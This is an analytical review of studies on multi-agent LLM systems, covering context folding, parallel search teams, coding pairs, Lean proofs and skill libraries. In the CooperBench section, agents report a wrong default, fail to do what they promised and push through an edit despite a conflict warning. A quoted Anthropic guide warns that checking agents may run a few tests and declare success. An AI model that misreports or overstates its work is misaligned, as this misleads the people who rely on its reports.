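*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more selective method. When the agent reaches a self-contained subtask, it works on it in a separate branch. When it finishes, it writes a short report, and the system removes the branch's other steps from the context. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 36-billion-parameter model to do this, and compared it with two alternatives trained on the same questions. All three could use about 327,000 tokens in total, but the folding and summarising agents held at most about 33,000 at a time. The table gives the percentage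 of tasks solved.

| Method | BrowseComp-Plus, untrained | BrowseComp-Plus, trained | SWE-bench Verified, untrained | SWE-bench Verified, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 47.8 | 54.0 | 55.2 | 57.4 |
| Summarise when full | 38.6 | 52.7 | 48.8 | 55.0 |
| Fold branches | 42.0 | 62.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |

Before training, the folding agent did worse than the agent that kept its full context, so the benefit of a fresh context does not always outweigh the drawbacks of handoffs. After training, the folding agent led by eight points on BrowseComp-Plus but by less than one point on SWE-bench. Part of the BrowseComp-Plus lead came from extra rewards that taught the agent when to open a branch and to stay on its subtask. With ordinary training, that lead was 2.7 points, or four questions out of 150. The folding agent also made nearly twice as many tool calls as the agent that kept its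 full context.

Sun and colleagues note that folding can be seen as a multi-agent system in which a main agent creates assistants as it needs them and waits for each to finish. When they let the branches run in parallel, the system read more web pages (110 against 80) but scored 61.3%, about the same as the sequential version. On these questions, at least, the benefit came from managing the context rather than from having several agents work at once.

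Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, found a different reason that a long context hurts performance. In their tests of four large open models, agents often gave up or offered a low-confidence answer long before their context was full. They did so more often as failed searches accumulated in the context. Telling the agents to keep searching had almost no effect.

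The researchers then compared seven ways of shortening the context on two of the models. All seven raised average accuracy over three sets of search questions, but the best method depended on the model. For Qwen3.5, folding with sub-agents raised accuracy the most, from 54.4% to 64.9%. For GLM-4.7, summarising at a fixed length raised accuracy from 51.8% to 60.4%, while folding reached 57.5%. Most of the methods also led to many more searches, so some of the gain came from the extra searching. Where agents seldom gave up, making several ordinary attempts and using a good rule to choose among them matched these methods for the same number of tool calls.

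Clearing a context has the same drawback as handing over to another agent. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) restarted agents from the same point with either their recent history or a summary. Agents given the summary took more actions that failed or were blocked, starting with their first action. Some of this harm is easy to miss because an agent can often look up again what the summary left out. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) found that this extra work can rise substantially while the share of completed tasks stays the same.

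The benefit also depends on task length, as Anchan and Sen's model predicts. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, compaction made models that tend to stop early do so less often on the longest tasks, but lowered their scores by eight points on short ones. It also raised the cost to between 1.2 and 1.8 times the original, because the agent had to rewrite its memory at every step.

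Compaction is also hard to time. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* points out that if an agent waits until its context is nearly full, it works for a long time among stale or mistaken text, and if it compacts at fixed intervals, it may do so in the middle of a subtask. Folding avoids both problems by following subtask boundaries. But *Beyond Compaction* (2026) objects that folding requires specially trained models and that its reports can introduce errors. The paper's alternative uses a dependency graph to decide which text to delete, without using a model to summarise anything.

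Better models may reduce the need to split long tasks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running sum of numbers looked up in a list. Models that answered without first reasoning became less accurate as the task went on, partly because having their own earlier mistakes in the context made further mistakes more likely. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models that reasoned before answering, and GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single response.

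In the ledger example, cutting *λ* to a tenth of its value would move the crossover from 22 transactions to 202 and the best turn length from four or five transactions to about 14. The crossover therefore has to be measured again for each new model. A long search can also run into many dead ends, which a running sum does not. The models that gave up early in Xia and colleagues' tests were newer than GPT-5 and reasoned before acting, so even a model that can count reliably for thousands of steps may benefit from a fresh context on such work.

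## Parallel work in practice: research, coding and mathematics

Many of the tasks discussed so far have been short or artificial. Developers also give agent teams larger jobs. Of these, gathering information, writing software and proving theorems seem to contain plenty of parallel work. On these jobs a team may be more accurate, faster or cheaper than one agent, but it is rarely all three.

### Research and wide searches

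Anthropic's Research feature, as the company described it in June 2025, uses an orchestrator that plans the research and starts several workers to search in parallel. On the company's internal research test, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 workers led by Claude Opus 4 beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Willison (2025), a programmer who had been sceptical of such systems, quotes an Anthropic example in which the task was to identify all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. The team split the job among its workers and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

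The 90.2% is a relative gain, and Anthropic did not give the underlying scores. If the maximum score is 100%, the single agent must have scored below 53%, which left the team plenty of room to improve on it.

The team also used more tokens. In Anthropic's data, agents typically use four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems use 15 times as many. A team therefore uses a little under four times as many tokens as a single agent, assuming that people give both the same kinds of request.

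Those extra tokens may explain much of the gain. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude research agent using multiple AI agents* reports that token use accounted for about 80% of the differences in performance in Anthropic's testing. That analysis used BrowseComp, a set of questions with hard-to-find answers, rather than the test that produced the 90.2%. Slashdot's *Anthropic Deploys Multiple Claude Agents for 'Research' Tool* reports Anthropic's explanation that teams do well mostly because they can use enough tokens to solve a problem.

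This is close to the sceptics' argument, except that a single Opus 4 agent had a context of 200,000 tokens and would have had to clear it along the way to read four times as much. Anthropic's figures don't include a single agent that did this with the team's budget.

The evidence on speed is mixed too. Anthropic reports that running three to five workers in parallel, each using several tools at once, cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. But this compares parallel workers with the same workers taking turns. A single agent does less work in total, so a team saves less time against it, if any. Suppose a team does *k* times as much work as a single agent, and working in parallel makes it *s* times faster than doing the same work in sequence. The team then takes *k*/*s* times as long as the single agent. With five times the work and a fourfold speed-up, it takes 25% longer.

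Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a later guide for developers, says that a team of agents uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. It says the main benefit of parallel agents is thoroughness, and warns that teams often take longer overall.

#### Teams trained to search in parallel

Anthropic steered its agents mainly through written instructions. Early versions started 50 workers for simple questions, and the agents distracted one another with updates. In 2026, two groups instead trained models to divide searches.

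The first was Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, whose model Kimi K2.5 can run as an "agent swarm" of up to 100 workers and 1,500 tool calls, according to Kimi's launch announcement. According to the technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot trained the orchestrator by reinforcement learning and left the workers unchanged. An orchestrator in training can end up doing all the work itself, so Moonshot rewarded it for starting workers. A second reward, for subtasks that workers finished, discouraged it from starting them needlessly. Moonshot reduced both rewards to zero during training, so that the orchestrator was eventually rewarded only for the quality of the result.

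Moonshot limited the swarm's critical steps, which are the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest worker at each stage. If the orchestrator takes one step and three workers take 4, 6 and 10, the stage counts as 11 critical steps, although the agents took 21 in total. The limit therefore controls elapsed time but lets total work grow with the number of workers.

On BrowseComp, the swarm scored 78.4% and an ordinary single agent scored 60.6%. However, a single agent that discarded its history when its context overflowed scored 74.9%, so managing context alone closed 14.3 points of the swarm's 17.8-point lead.

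The swarm's advantage in speed is clearer. Moonshot measured it on WideSearch, a benchmark of 200 tasks that each require a table of facts about many things. The main score, item F1, is high only if the agent finds most of the correct entries and adds few wrong ones. The swarm can start 100 workers but reached a target score only 3 to 4.5 times as fast as the single agent, with the advantage growing as the target rose from 30% to 70%.

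Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *WideSeek-R1*. They trained two versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the same data with the same tools. One version worked alone, while the other served as both the orchestrator and its workers, with up to ten workers at a time. The table includes their results.

| Test | Single agent | Team | What the two sides shared |
|---|---|---|---|
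| Anthropic's internal research test | not published | 90.2% higher | Lead model |
| Kimi K2.5, BrowseComp | 60.6 (74.9 with context clearing) | 78.4 | Base model |
| Kimi K2.5, WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 | Base model |
| Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's own swarm test | 41.6 | 58.3 | Base model |
| WideSeek-R1, WideSearch | 28.1 | 40.0 | Base model, training data, tools |
| WideSeek-R1, short-answer questions | 57.0 | 59.0 | Base model, training data, tools |

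None of these comparisons matched total compute. Moonshot also designed its own test to reward parallel work, with tasks such as reading more than 100 documents.

The last two rows are the best evidence here that width matters. The same trained team led by 11.9 points on wide tables but by only 2 points across seven sets of short-answer questions. The contrast is large, although the scores use different scales. An untrained team also beat an untrained single agent on wide tables, by 31.2 to 20.1, so training was not the main reason for the lead there.

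The budgets were very unequal, though. During training, the team could use up to 2,000 worker turns (ten rounds of ten workers with 20 turns each), while the single agent had at most 50. More turns might not have closed the gap, since the untrained single agent soon stopped improving as its context filled. A fairer comparison would have used a single agent that cleared its context after each part of the table.

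Collecting more facts rarely produced a fully correct table. The trained team got every entry right on 0.4% of its attempts and the single agent on 0.3%, or about three and two attempts out of 800. The trained team kept improving up to ten workers, but the untrained team did worse with ten than with fewer, probably because the orchestrator could not sort out the workers' conflicting answers.

### Code that looks separable

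Coding tasks can be hard to divide among agents, even though software comes in files, functions and features. In a 2025 passage that Slashdot quotes, Anthropic wrote that most coding tasks have fewer truly parallel parts than research does, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time.

Walden Yan of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, made a stronger argument the same month in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025). Yan argued that every action involves decisions that the agent never states. In Yan's example, a team must copy the game Flappy Bird. One worker makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and another makes a bird that neither looks nor moves like the original. A final agent then has to combine two pieces that don't fit. Giving both workers the full task doesn't solve the problem, because the task leaves those choices open. Yan recommended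 having one agent do all the work in a single continuous run.

Cognition later accepted the use of additional agents for reading. In October 2025 it released SWE-grep, a model for a worker that searches a codebase with many parallel tool calls and passes the relevant files to the main agent, which still writes the code. Workers that only read can't make conflicting changes, though they can still miss relevant information.

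#### Two agents on one codebase

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when two agents write code at the same time. Its 652 tasks come from 12 open-source software libraries, and each has two small features to add to the same version of a library. The researchers wrote a joint solution to prove that the features are compatible, but the features usually affect the same code. In 77% of the tasks, the researchers' separate solutions for the two features conflicted.

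In the paired condition, each agent saw only its own feature and worked on its own copy of the code. The agents could message each other at any time. Afterwards, the researchers merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features. If an ordinary merge failed, they tried keeping both sides' changes, and then used a small model to clear up trivial conflicts. In the solo condition, one agent added both features.

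| Model | Solved by one agent | Solved by a pair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) |

The pairs solved 46% fewer tasks overall. (Khatua and colleagues also put the loss at 30%, 41% and around 50%, using different measures and sets of models.) A lack of compute can't explain the result, because each agent could take up to 100 actions, which gave a pair twice as many as a single agent, and raising the limit did not help. However, the scores leave out elapsed time, the measure on which two agents would have had the best chance of beating one.

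Messages did not help either once the merging improved. The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on communication, which reduced conflicts. With an ordinary merge, GPT-5 pairs passed 20% of the tasks with messages and 14% without. With the study's other merging methods, both groups passed 28%, so the messages had mostly done what a merging program could do with less computation.

In one failure, two agents agreed on where to edit the code but not on what it should do. Each had to add an option to the same function, which sorts items into groups. One option controlled whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same group, and was supposed to be off by default. The agents exchanged ten messages totalling more than 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each would edit. The second agent added both options to its copy to avoid a conflict, but reported the wrong default for the capitalization option,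 and neither agent noticed.

To find the causes, the researchers read the records of 50 failed runs. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing and the other carried on as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. In the other 26%, the agents failed to communicate, for example by leaving a direct question unanswered. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reproduces an exchange in which one agent warned that an edit would cause a conflict, and its partner said it would make the edit anyway.

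On 46 tasks, success fell as groups grew, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is natural if each extra agent adds a feature that has to work. Conflicts between pairs of agents would make the decline steeper, because two agents form one pair, three form three and four form six. Suppose each agent gets its own feature right 88.5% of the time and each pair clashes 12.5% of the time. The success rates would then be about 69%, 46% and 28%, close to the real ones. Three results are too few to confirm this explanation, but the calculation shows how quickly small risks of conflict can add up.

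The researchers chose features that overlap, so CooperBench shows the effect of overlapping work but not how often ordinary programming tasks overlap this much. The pairs also had a handicap that few human programmers would accept, since neither agent could run the combined code before the researchers graded it. The single agent could test both features together and fix what broke. An extra agent that merged and repaired the changes might recover part of the loss. According to Stanford HAI, the researchers suggest more frequent integration checks, ways to verify that agents have done what they said they would, and training that rewards coordination.

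#### How many agents for a web application

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for the best team size. Their title refers to Frederick Brooks's book on software projects, which argues that adding programmers can make a late project later. They had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library management system. The number of tokens used per agent was lowest with about eight agents for most of the applications and with six for a ticket-booking site.

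Total token use still rose as teams grew, so the smallest teams cost the least. If one agent used 100,000 tokens and eight used 400,000, the number of tokens per agent would halve while the total quadrupled. Tokens per agent also does not reflect how well the application works or how long it took to build, so a team of eight could have the best figure and still be slower, more expensive and produce a worse application than one agent.

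In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues measured the quality and time of a team of specialists under a central coordinator and of the coding agent Claude Code on five applications. The team completed 85.7% of the required functions and Claude Code 82.0%, using almost the same number of tokens (7,437 and 7,280). The team took longer (215 seconds against 160), mostly because of one application.

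This is one of the few coding comparisons with nearly equal token use, but the 3.7-point lead in quality is too small to mean much and could easily disappear if the researchers repeated the experiment. They ran their team on the same five applications in another comparison, and it scored 78% rather than 100% on the equipment-borrowing system.

#### Where to divide the work

Anthropic's guide recommends dividing software work by what each agent needs to know rather than by role. The agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because it already knows why the code works as it does. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work.

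One of the guide's examples of a good division is to have one agent build a website's visible pages and another build the server behind them, provided that a precise contract specifies what passes between the two. A separate agent can also check finished work, because it needs only the product and the requirements. But Anthropic warns that a checking agent may run one or two tests and declare success, so its instructions must require the full set.

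This is practical advice from a company that sells agents, with few measurements to support it. But it is consistent with the CooperBench failures, in which agents lacked both a precise contract and a way to check the combined result.

### Mathematics with a proof checker

Teams of agents have also produced striking recent results in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents had found the solution in 88 hours. As Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), the computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

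Two other projects turned existing human proofs into a form that a computer can check. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how dozens of agents under one researcher did this for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) announces that dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, did it in 24 days for the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is about 15,000 pages long.

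Several agents can work on a long proof in parallel, even though it consists of smaller results, called lemmas, that build on one another in long chains. An agent that uses a lemma needs only its statement, not its proof. In Lean, a programming language for checkable proofs, a mathematician or an orchestrator can write all the statements first and leave placeholders for the proofs. One agent can then prove the tenth lemma on the assumption that the ninth is true, while another proves the ninth.

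In the ledger from the first section, nobody can work out the tenth balance before knowing the ninth. A finished mathematical proof is just as sequential, but if the statements of its lemmas are known in advance, agents can prove them all at the same time.

Lean also makes results easy to combine. When an agent delivers a proof, Lean checks every step, and the proof replaces the placeholder, regardless of how the agent found it or how many attempts failed first.

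This makes repeated attempts unusually effective. In Tang and colleagues' formula, a team's success depends on *r*, the chance that a selector recognises a correct answer, and *r* is practically 1 when Lean checks proofs of a stated lemma. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one valid proof. In a web search, by contrast, someone still has to decide which of the conflicting answers is right.

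The statements are the weak point, because Lean checks that a proof establishes its statement, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended. A wrong definition can therefore affect everything built on it, much like the wrong default in the CooperBench example. A false lemma can also waste the work of every agent that relied on it. Axiom's project exposed errors in the published arguments, though most were minor.

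Choosing the statements is much easier when there is a human proof to follow. For an open problem, someone must first find a promising route, and that search may be more sequential. The dispute over the Navier–Stokes result matters here partly for this reason. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If the main idea came from outside, the 10,000 agents' work is evidence that a team can carry out a plan, but weaker evidence that it can find one.

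These projects also don't show that several agents were necessary. Their headline figures have no single-agent comparison, so they don't separate the effect of teamwork from the effects of a strong model, a large budget and a reliable checker. The clearest advantage is in elapsed time. If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, their combined running time would have been about 100 years. A single agent might have needed much less time, since many agents may have repeated each other's work or followed dead ends, but it would hardly have finished in 88 hours.

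### Independence while the work is under way

A dependency graph would predict the wrong results for both CooperBench and the formal proofs, because it leaves out how much each agent needs to know about the others' unfinished work. On a graph, the two CooperBench features look ideal for two agents because neither depends on the other, while the lemmas look poorly suited to parallel work because they have many dependencies.

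| Job | What agents need from each other while working | Combining the parts | Checking the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in a wide table | Almost nothing | Add the entries, settle conflicts | Difficult without searching again |
| Adding two features to the same code | Each other's design choices | Merge edits that may overlap | Tests, but only fully after merging |
| Proving lemmas in Lean | Statements fixed in advance | Replace each placeholder | Automatic, one lemma at a time |

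The number of parts is a poorer guide to whether several agents will help. The CooperBench pairs struggled with just two features, while dozens of agents can work on a formal proof. Wide searches fall between these cases. Their parts are independent, so workers find more facts, but there is no easy way to check those facts, and complete tables remain rare.

Developers can make a programming job more like the formal proofs by settling the shared decisions before the agents start. For the two options in the grouping function, they would have written a single line with both names and default values, and a test for each option.

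## Tasks that need many tools or kinds of expertise

A task can need many skills even when none of the work can run in parallel. In the first section, a patent application passed from a chemist to a lawyer to a translator, so three agents would finish it no sooner than one. Specialists can help with such a task only by doing each part better. In Tang and colleagues' model, teams gain more when each step needs more capabilities, but the agents are identical and the gain comes from extra attempts. Specialists may do better because each has fewer tools and instructions to deal with, or runs on a model with different knowledge.

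### Shorter tool lists and extra boundaries

Anthropic advises developers to consider specialist agents when a single agent has more than about 15 to 20 tools, when its tools come from unrelated areas, or when adding a tool makes it worse at jobs it could already do. In one example, an assistant works with a company's customer records, marketing software and messaging system. Each system has 10 to 15 operations, and a single agent with over 40 tools often confuses similar ones. Anthropic's solution is an orchestrator that passes each request to a specialist in one system. A single agent's instructions can also conflict, for example if it should be patient when giving support but critical when reviewing code. Anthropic gives no data for the threshold of 15 to 20 tools and expects it to shift as models improve.

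Every boundary between specialists also adds risk. The orchestrator may choose the wrong specialist, and the handoff may leave out something important. Suppose an agent with 40 tools picks the right tool 85% of the time, while a specialist with 12 tools does so 95% of the time. The specialists do better only if the orchestrator routes more than 89.5% of requests correctly (0.85/0.95), before counting any loss in the handoff.

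There is little direct evidence on this trade-off. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), agents bid in auctions for control of a task. On a financial benchmark, specialists kept winning auctions against a generalist that had all four tools. The paper attributes this to the generalist's instructions, which had to cover everything from searching to checking figures. But winning auctions does not necessarily mean solving more tasks, and the experiment does not show how well the generalist would do alone.

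*OptAgent* (2026), a study of agents that help run buildings, found that choosing the right specialist was often easier than choosing among similar functions and filling in their settings correctly over several steps. A specialist still has to choose functions and fill in their settings, although having fewer functions to choose from may make this easier.

### The tool-count result in the Kim study

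Kim and colleagues report that coordination overhead does more harm on tasks with many tools. They base this on a regression in which the interaction between the number of tools and efficiency has a coefficient of −0.096 (95% confidence interval −0.154 to −0.037). Efficiency here is the success rate divided by the number of turns relative to a single agent.

The negative coefficient fits that reading poorly, because it means that high efficiency contributes less to the predicted score as the number of tools rises. Efficiency is highest for the single agent, at 0.466, and lowest for the hybrid team, at 0.074, so this term alone favours teams on tool-heavy tasks. The interaction between overhead and tools is in the direction Kim and colleagues suggest. Its coefficient was −0.162 and highly significant on the first four benchmarks, but only −0.033 and not significant on all six.

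Neither term can isolate the effect of tools, because each benchmark has a single tool count: 2 for Terminal-Bench, 3 for BrowseComp-Plus, 4 for PlanCraft, 5 for Finance-Agent, 7 for SWE-bench Verified and 16 for Workbench. Anything else unusual about Workbench can therefore appear in the regression as an effect of its tools. PlanCraft and Finance-Agent differ by only one tool, yet they produced the study's largest loss and largest gain, respectively. With cluster-robust standard errors, the p-value for the efficiency term rises from 0.002 to 0.205.

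The Workbench results don't show a heavy penalty either. The decentralised team scored 3.5 points above the single agent, and the centralised and hybrid teams scored less than one point below it. Kim and colleagues say the hybrid team's score collapsed to 21% on Workbench, but their main results imply about 62%. They also recommend peer teams for tasks with 16 tools, arguing that parallel work and redundancy outweigh the lost efficiency.

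Because every arrangement had the same tools, the study tested coordination on tool-heavy tasks, not whether agents choose better from shorter lists.

### One agent with a library of skills

A single agent can also get specialist instructions only when it needs them. A skill is a set of instructions for one kind of job, with a short description that helps the agent decide when to use it. Some skills also include a tool. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Li (2026) turned three small teams of agents into single agents with three or four skills each. In the school mathematics team, for example, one agent broke down the problem, another solved it and a third checked the solution. The single agent that replaced them did all three jobs in one response. Both versions ran on GPT-4o-mini.

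| Task | Accuracy, team | Accuracy, one agent | Tokens, team | Tokens, one agent | Seconds, team | Seconds, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 94% | 92% | 1,407 | 616 | 10.6 | 7.5 |
| Programming | 100% | 100% | 1,400 | 749 | 7.2 | 3.0 |
| Multi-hop questions | 84% | 88% | 4,359 | 1,816 | 11.7 | 4.6 |

On average, the single agent used 54% fewer tokens and took half as long. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the programming score measures only whether the code has valid syntax, not whether it works. The single agent also used all its skills on every task, so it never had to choose between them.

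#### When the library grows

Li tested that choice separately with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. Each model saw a list of skill descriptions and a request, and had to name the right skill. Accuracy was above 90% with up to 20 skills, declined steadily beyond 30, and was about 20% with 200. For a library of *N* skills, Li fitted the curve

accuracy ≈ *α* / [1 + (*N*/*κ*)^*γ*],

where *α* is the accuracy with few skills, *κ* is the library size at which accuracy has halved, and *γ* sets how steeply it falls. For GPT-4o-mini, *κ* is about 92 and *γ* is 1.72. Li describes the result as a phase transition, but the fitted curve has no sudden break. It passes through roughly 90% at 20 skills, 72% at 50 and 45% at 100.

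Similarity between skills seems to matter more than their number. With 20 clearly different skills, both models chose correctly every time. When the 20 consisted of ten pairs of similar skills, such as calculating a sum and calculating an average, accuracy fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. The full library of 200 skills also contained many similar ones, with five in each of 40 categories. An agent that always found the right category and then guessed within it would also be right 20% of the time.

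Longer instructions made no clear difference, even at about 300 tokens per skill. This counts against the idea that specialists do better because they have less to read, although Li concedes the test instructions may have been too simple to cause trouble.

Grouping the skills made the models more accurate. In libraries of 60 or more skills, GPT-4o-mini chose correctly about 45% of the time from a single list, and 83% to 85% of the time when it first picked a group and then a skill within it. GPT-4o improved from about 63% to 72%. An orchestrator that routes requests to specialists narrows the choice in the same way, but a grouped menu does so without handing the task to another agent. These scores may exaggerate how much selection errors matter in practice, since some groups contained near-synonyms such as "Calculate Sum" and "Compute Total", and picking the wrong one might do no harm.

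As another alternative to specialists, Anthropic suggests a search tool that lets an agent find other tools as it needs them. The company says this can cut token use by up to 85% and improve the agent's choice of tools. Similar tools can cause problems for search too. In *Beyond Static Tools* (2026), a study of scientific problem-solving, expanding a library from 100 to 500 tools sometimes lowered accuracy. Near-duplicates, such as two thermodynamic calculators with slightly different assumptions, crowded the right tool out of the search results.

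The models Li tested are now old, and newer ones may handle much larger skill libraries. But under Li's conditions, a single agent with skills cannot exactly replace a team, at any library size, if the team's agents have private information, need to produce independent answers or run on different models.

### Different instructions or different models

Agents can specialise by having different instructions or by running on different models. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*. The instructions gave agents roles, such as expert mathematician or careful logician, and the models were three small open ones, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Teams of 2 to 16 agents either voted or debated on seven benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge.

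| What differed between agents | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones, voting | The same, debate | Best accuracy, voting | Best accuracy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 16 | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| Instructions | 8 | 12 | 66.0% | 66.1% |
| Models | 4 | 4 | 71.5% | 71.3% |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 76.9% | 77.4% |

Different instructions alone added about half a point to the best accuracy, while different models added about six points. This fits Jwalapuram and colleagues' finding that expert roles did not help a team whose agents shared one model.

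Yang and colleagues explain the results in terms of effective channels, which are independent sources of evidence about the answer. If each channel supplies any missing piece of evidence with probability *α*, *K* channels leave at most (1 − *α*)^*K* of the original uncertainty. With *α* = 0.3, two channels leave at most 49% and four leave at most 24%. Sixteen agents that reason alike may provide little more than one channel.

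To estimate the number of channels without an answer key, the researchers measured how much the agents' written responses differed. The estimate is 1 if the responses are all alike and equals the number of agents if they have nothing in common. On science questions answered by vote, giving the agents different instructions raised the estimate from 1.20 to 1.35 but accuracy only from 81.3% to 81.5%. Using different models instead raised the estimate only to 1.25 but accuracy to 83.8%. Responses can evidently differ a lot in wording without adding much new evidence.

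The comparison is also biased towards the mixed teams, because a mixed team only had to beat the average score of three teams of identical agents, one for each model. If those three teams scored 75%, 62% and 60%, a mixed team that scored 71% would beat their average but not the best of them.

*Which Models Work Well Together* (2026) proposes choosing the members of a mixed team by testing candidate models in advance and favouring those that are accurate but make different mistakes. These teams did better than teams chosen for accuracy alone, but that comparison doesn't show whether they beat the best single model.

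#### Choosing one model for each request

Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules*, argue that no model is best at everything. They point out that three different models led three general leaderboards in November 2024. Those models are now out of date, but the argument would apply whenever models have different strengths. It also supports sending each request to the most suitable model, which doesn't require models to work together.

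A system with several specialist models needs a good way to choose among them. *Picking the Right Specialist* (2026) tested this on questions about medical images. The best single model answered 63.2% correctly. A trained selector, which chose one model for each question, reached 72.0%, and a perfect selector would have reached 96.5%. But some simpler selectors did worse than always using the best single model, and one scored only 41.5%.

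### Mixed teams in the Kim study

Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed-model teams on 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions and compared each with a team made up entirely of its stronger model. The seven teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average. The six teams of peers scored 2.0 points higher on average, a gain of only two questions, and their results ranged from six points lower to six points higher.

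Twelve of the 13 teams combined a strong and a weak model from the same company, so they tested differences in ability more than differences in knowledge. The only team that mixed companies used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the orchestrator and GPT-5 for the workers. It scored 17%, the lowest of the 13 and 20 points below the all-Gemini team, but one team is too little evidence to conclude that mixing companies lowers scores.

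In teams with an orchestrator, stronger models seem to be more useful as workers than as the orchestrator. For all three companies, the differences were small, but a weak orchestrator with strong workers did better than a strong orchestrator with weak workers: 21% against 19% for OpenAI's models, 42% against 37% for Anthropic's, and 23% against 18% for Google's.

The Anthropic results depend on which baseline is right. The table of mixed teams implies that the team made up only of strong Claude models scored 43%, one point more than the better mixed team. Kim and colleagues give the same baseline as 32% in a figure. With that baseline, the better mixed team would be ten points ahead, and the average loss under an orchestrator would fall to about nine points.

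### Whether teams defer to the member who knows best

A team with the right expertise can still waste it if the other agents overrule the expert. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, had four different models discuss each question for four rounds and then vote. In one condition, the researchers used the models' separate answers to identify the member with the most expertise on the question, and told the team which member it was. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, out of 100 per benchmark.

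| Benchmark | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (many subjects) | 86.5 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 78.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 29.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |

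The team scored below its best member on all five benchmarks when it wasn't told which member was the expert on each question, though the gap was two points or less on four of them. When it was told, it beat its best member on four of the five. A real system would rarely have this information, because the experiment used the answer key to identify the expert.

The paper's main result, that teams fall short of their expert by 6.3% to 41.1%, needs careful interpretation because it compares teams that did not know which member was the expert with the ideal in the last column, which no single model reached. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the gap was 41.1%, telling the team which member was the expert reduced it to 24%.

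Pappu and colleagues found that agents failed even more strongly to defer to experts in exercises from research on human teams, using the older models Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. In one exercise, agents ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon, and only one agent had the official reasoning. Telling the team which agent was the expert did not help. In one discussion, the expert explained that a heating unit was unnecessary because spacesuits control temperature, and another agent proposed moving it up to eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more made larger errors, and so did larger teams. However, compromising also meant that one agent with a deliberately bad ranking did little damage.

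Some versions of these exercises came closer to a task that needs several kinds of expertise, because each agent held a different part of the information. In a mock student election, each agent knew hidden facts about one candidate. Teams made errors 66% larger than an expert's when nobody knew who held which facts, and 17% larger when the researchers told them. On the Moon exercise, telling them this reduced the excess error only from 113% to 110%.

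Pappu and colleagues conclude that current teams probably need explicit roles and a planned workflow. For the patent application, that could mean letting the chemist decide questions of chemistry instead of putting them to a vote.
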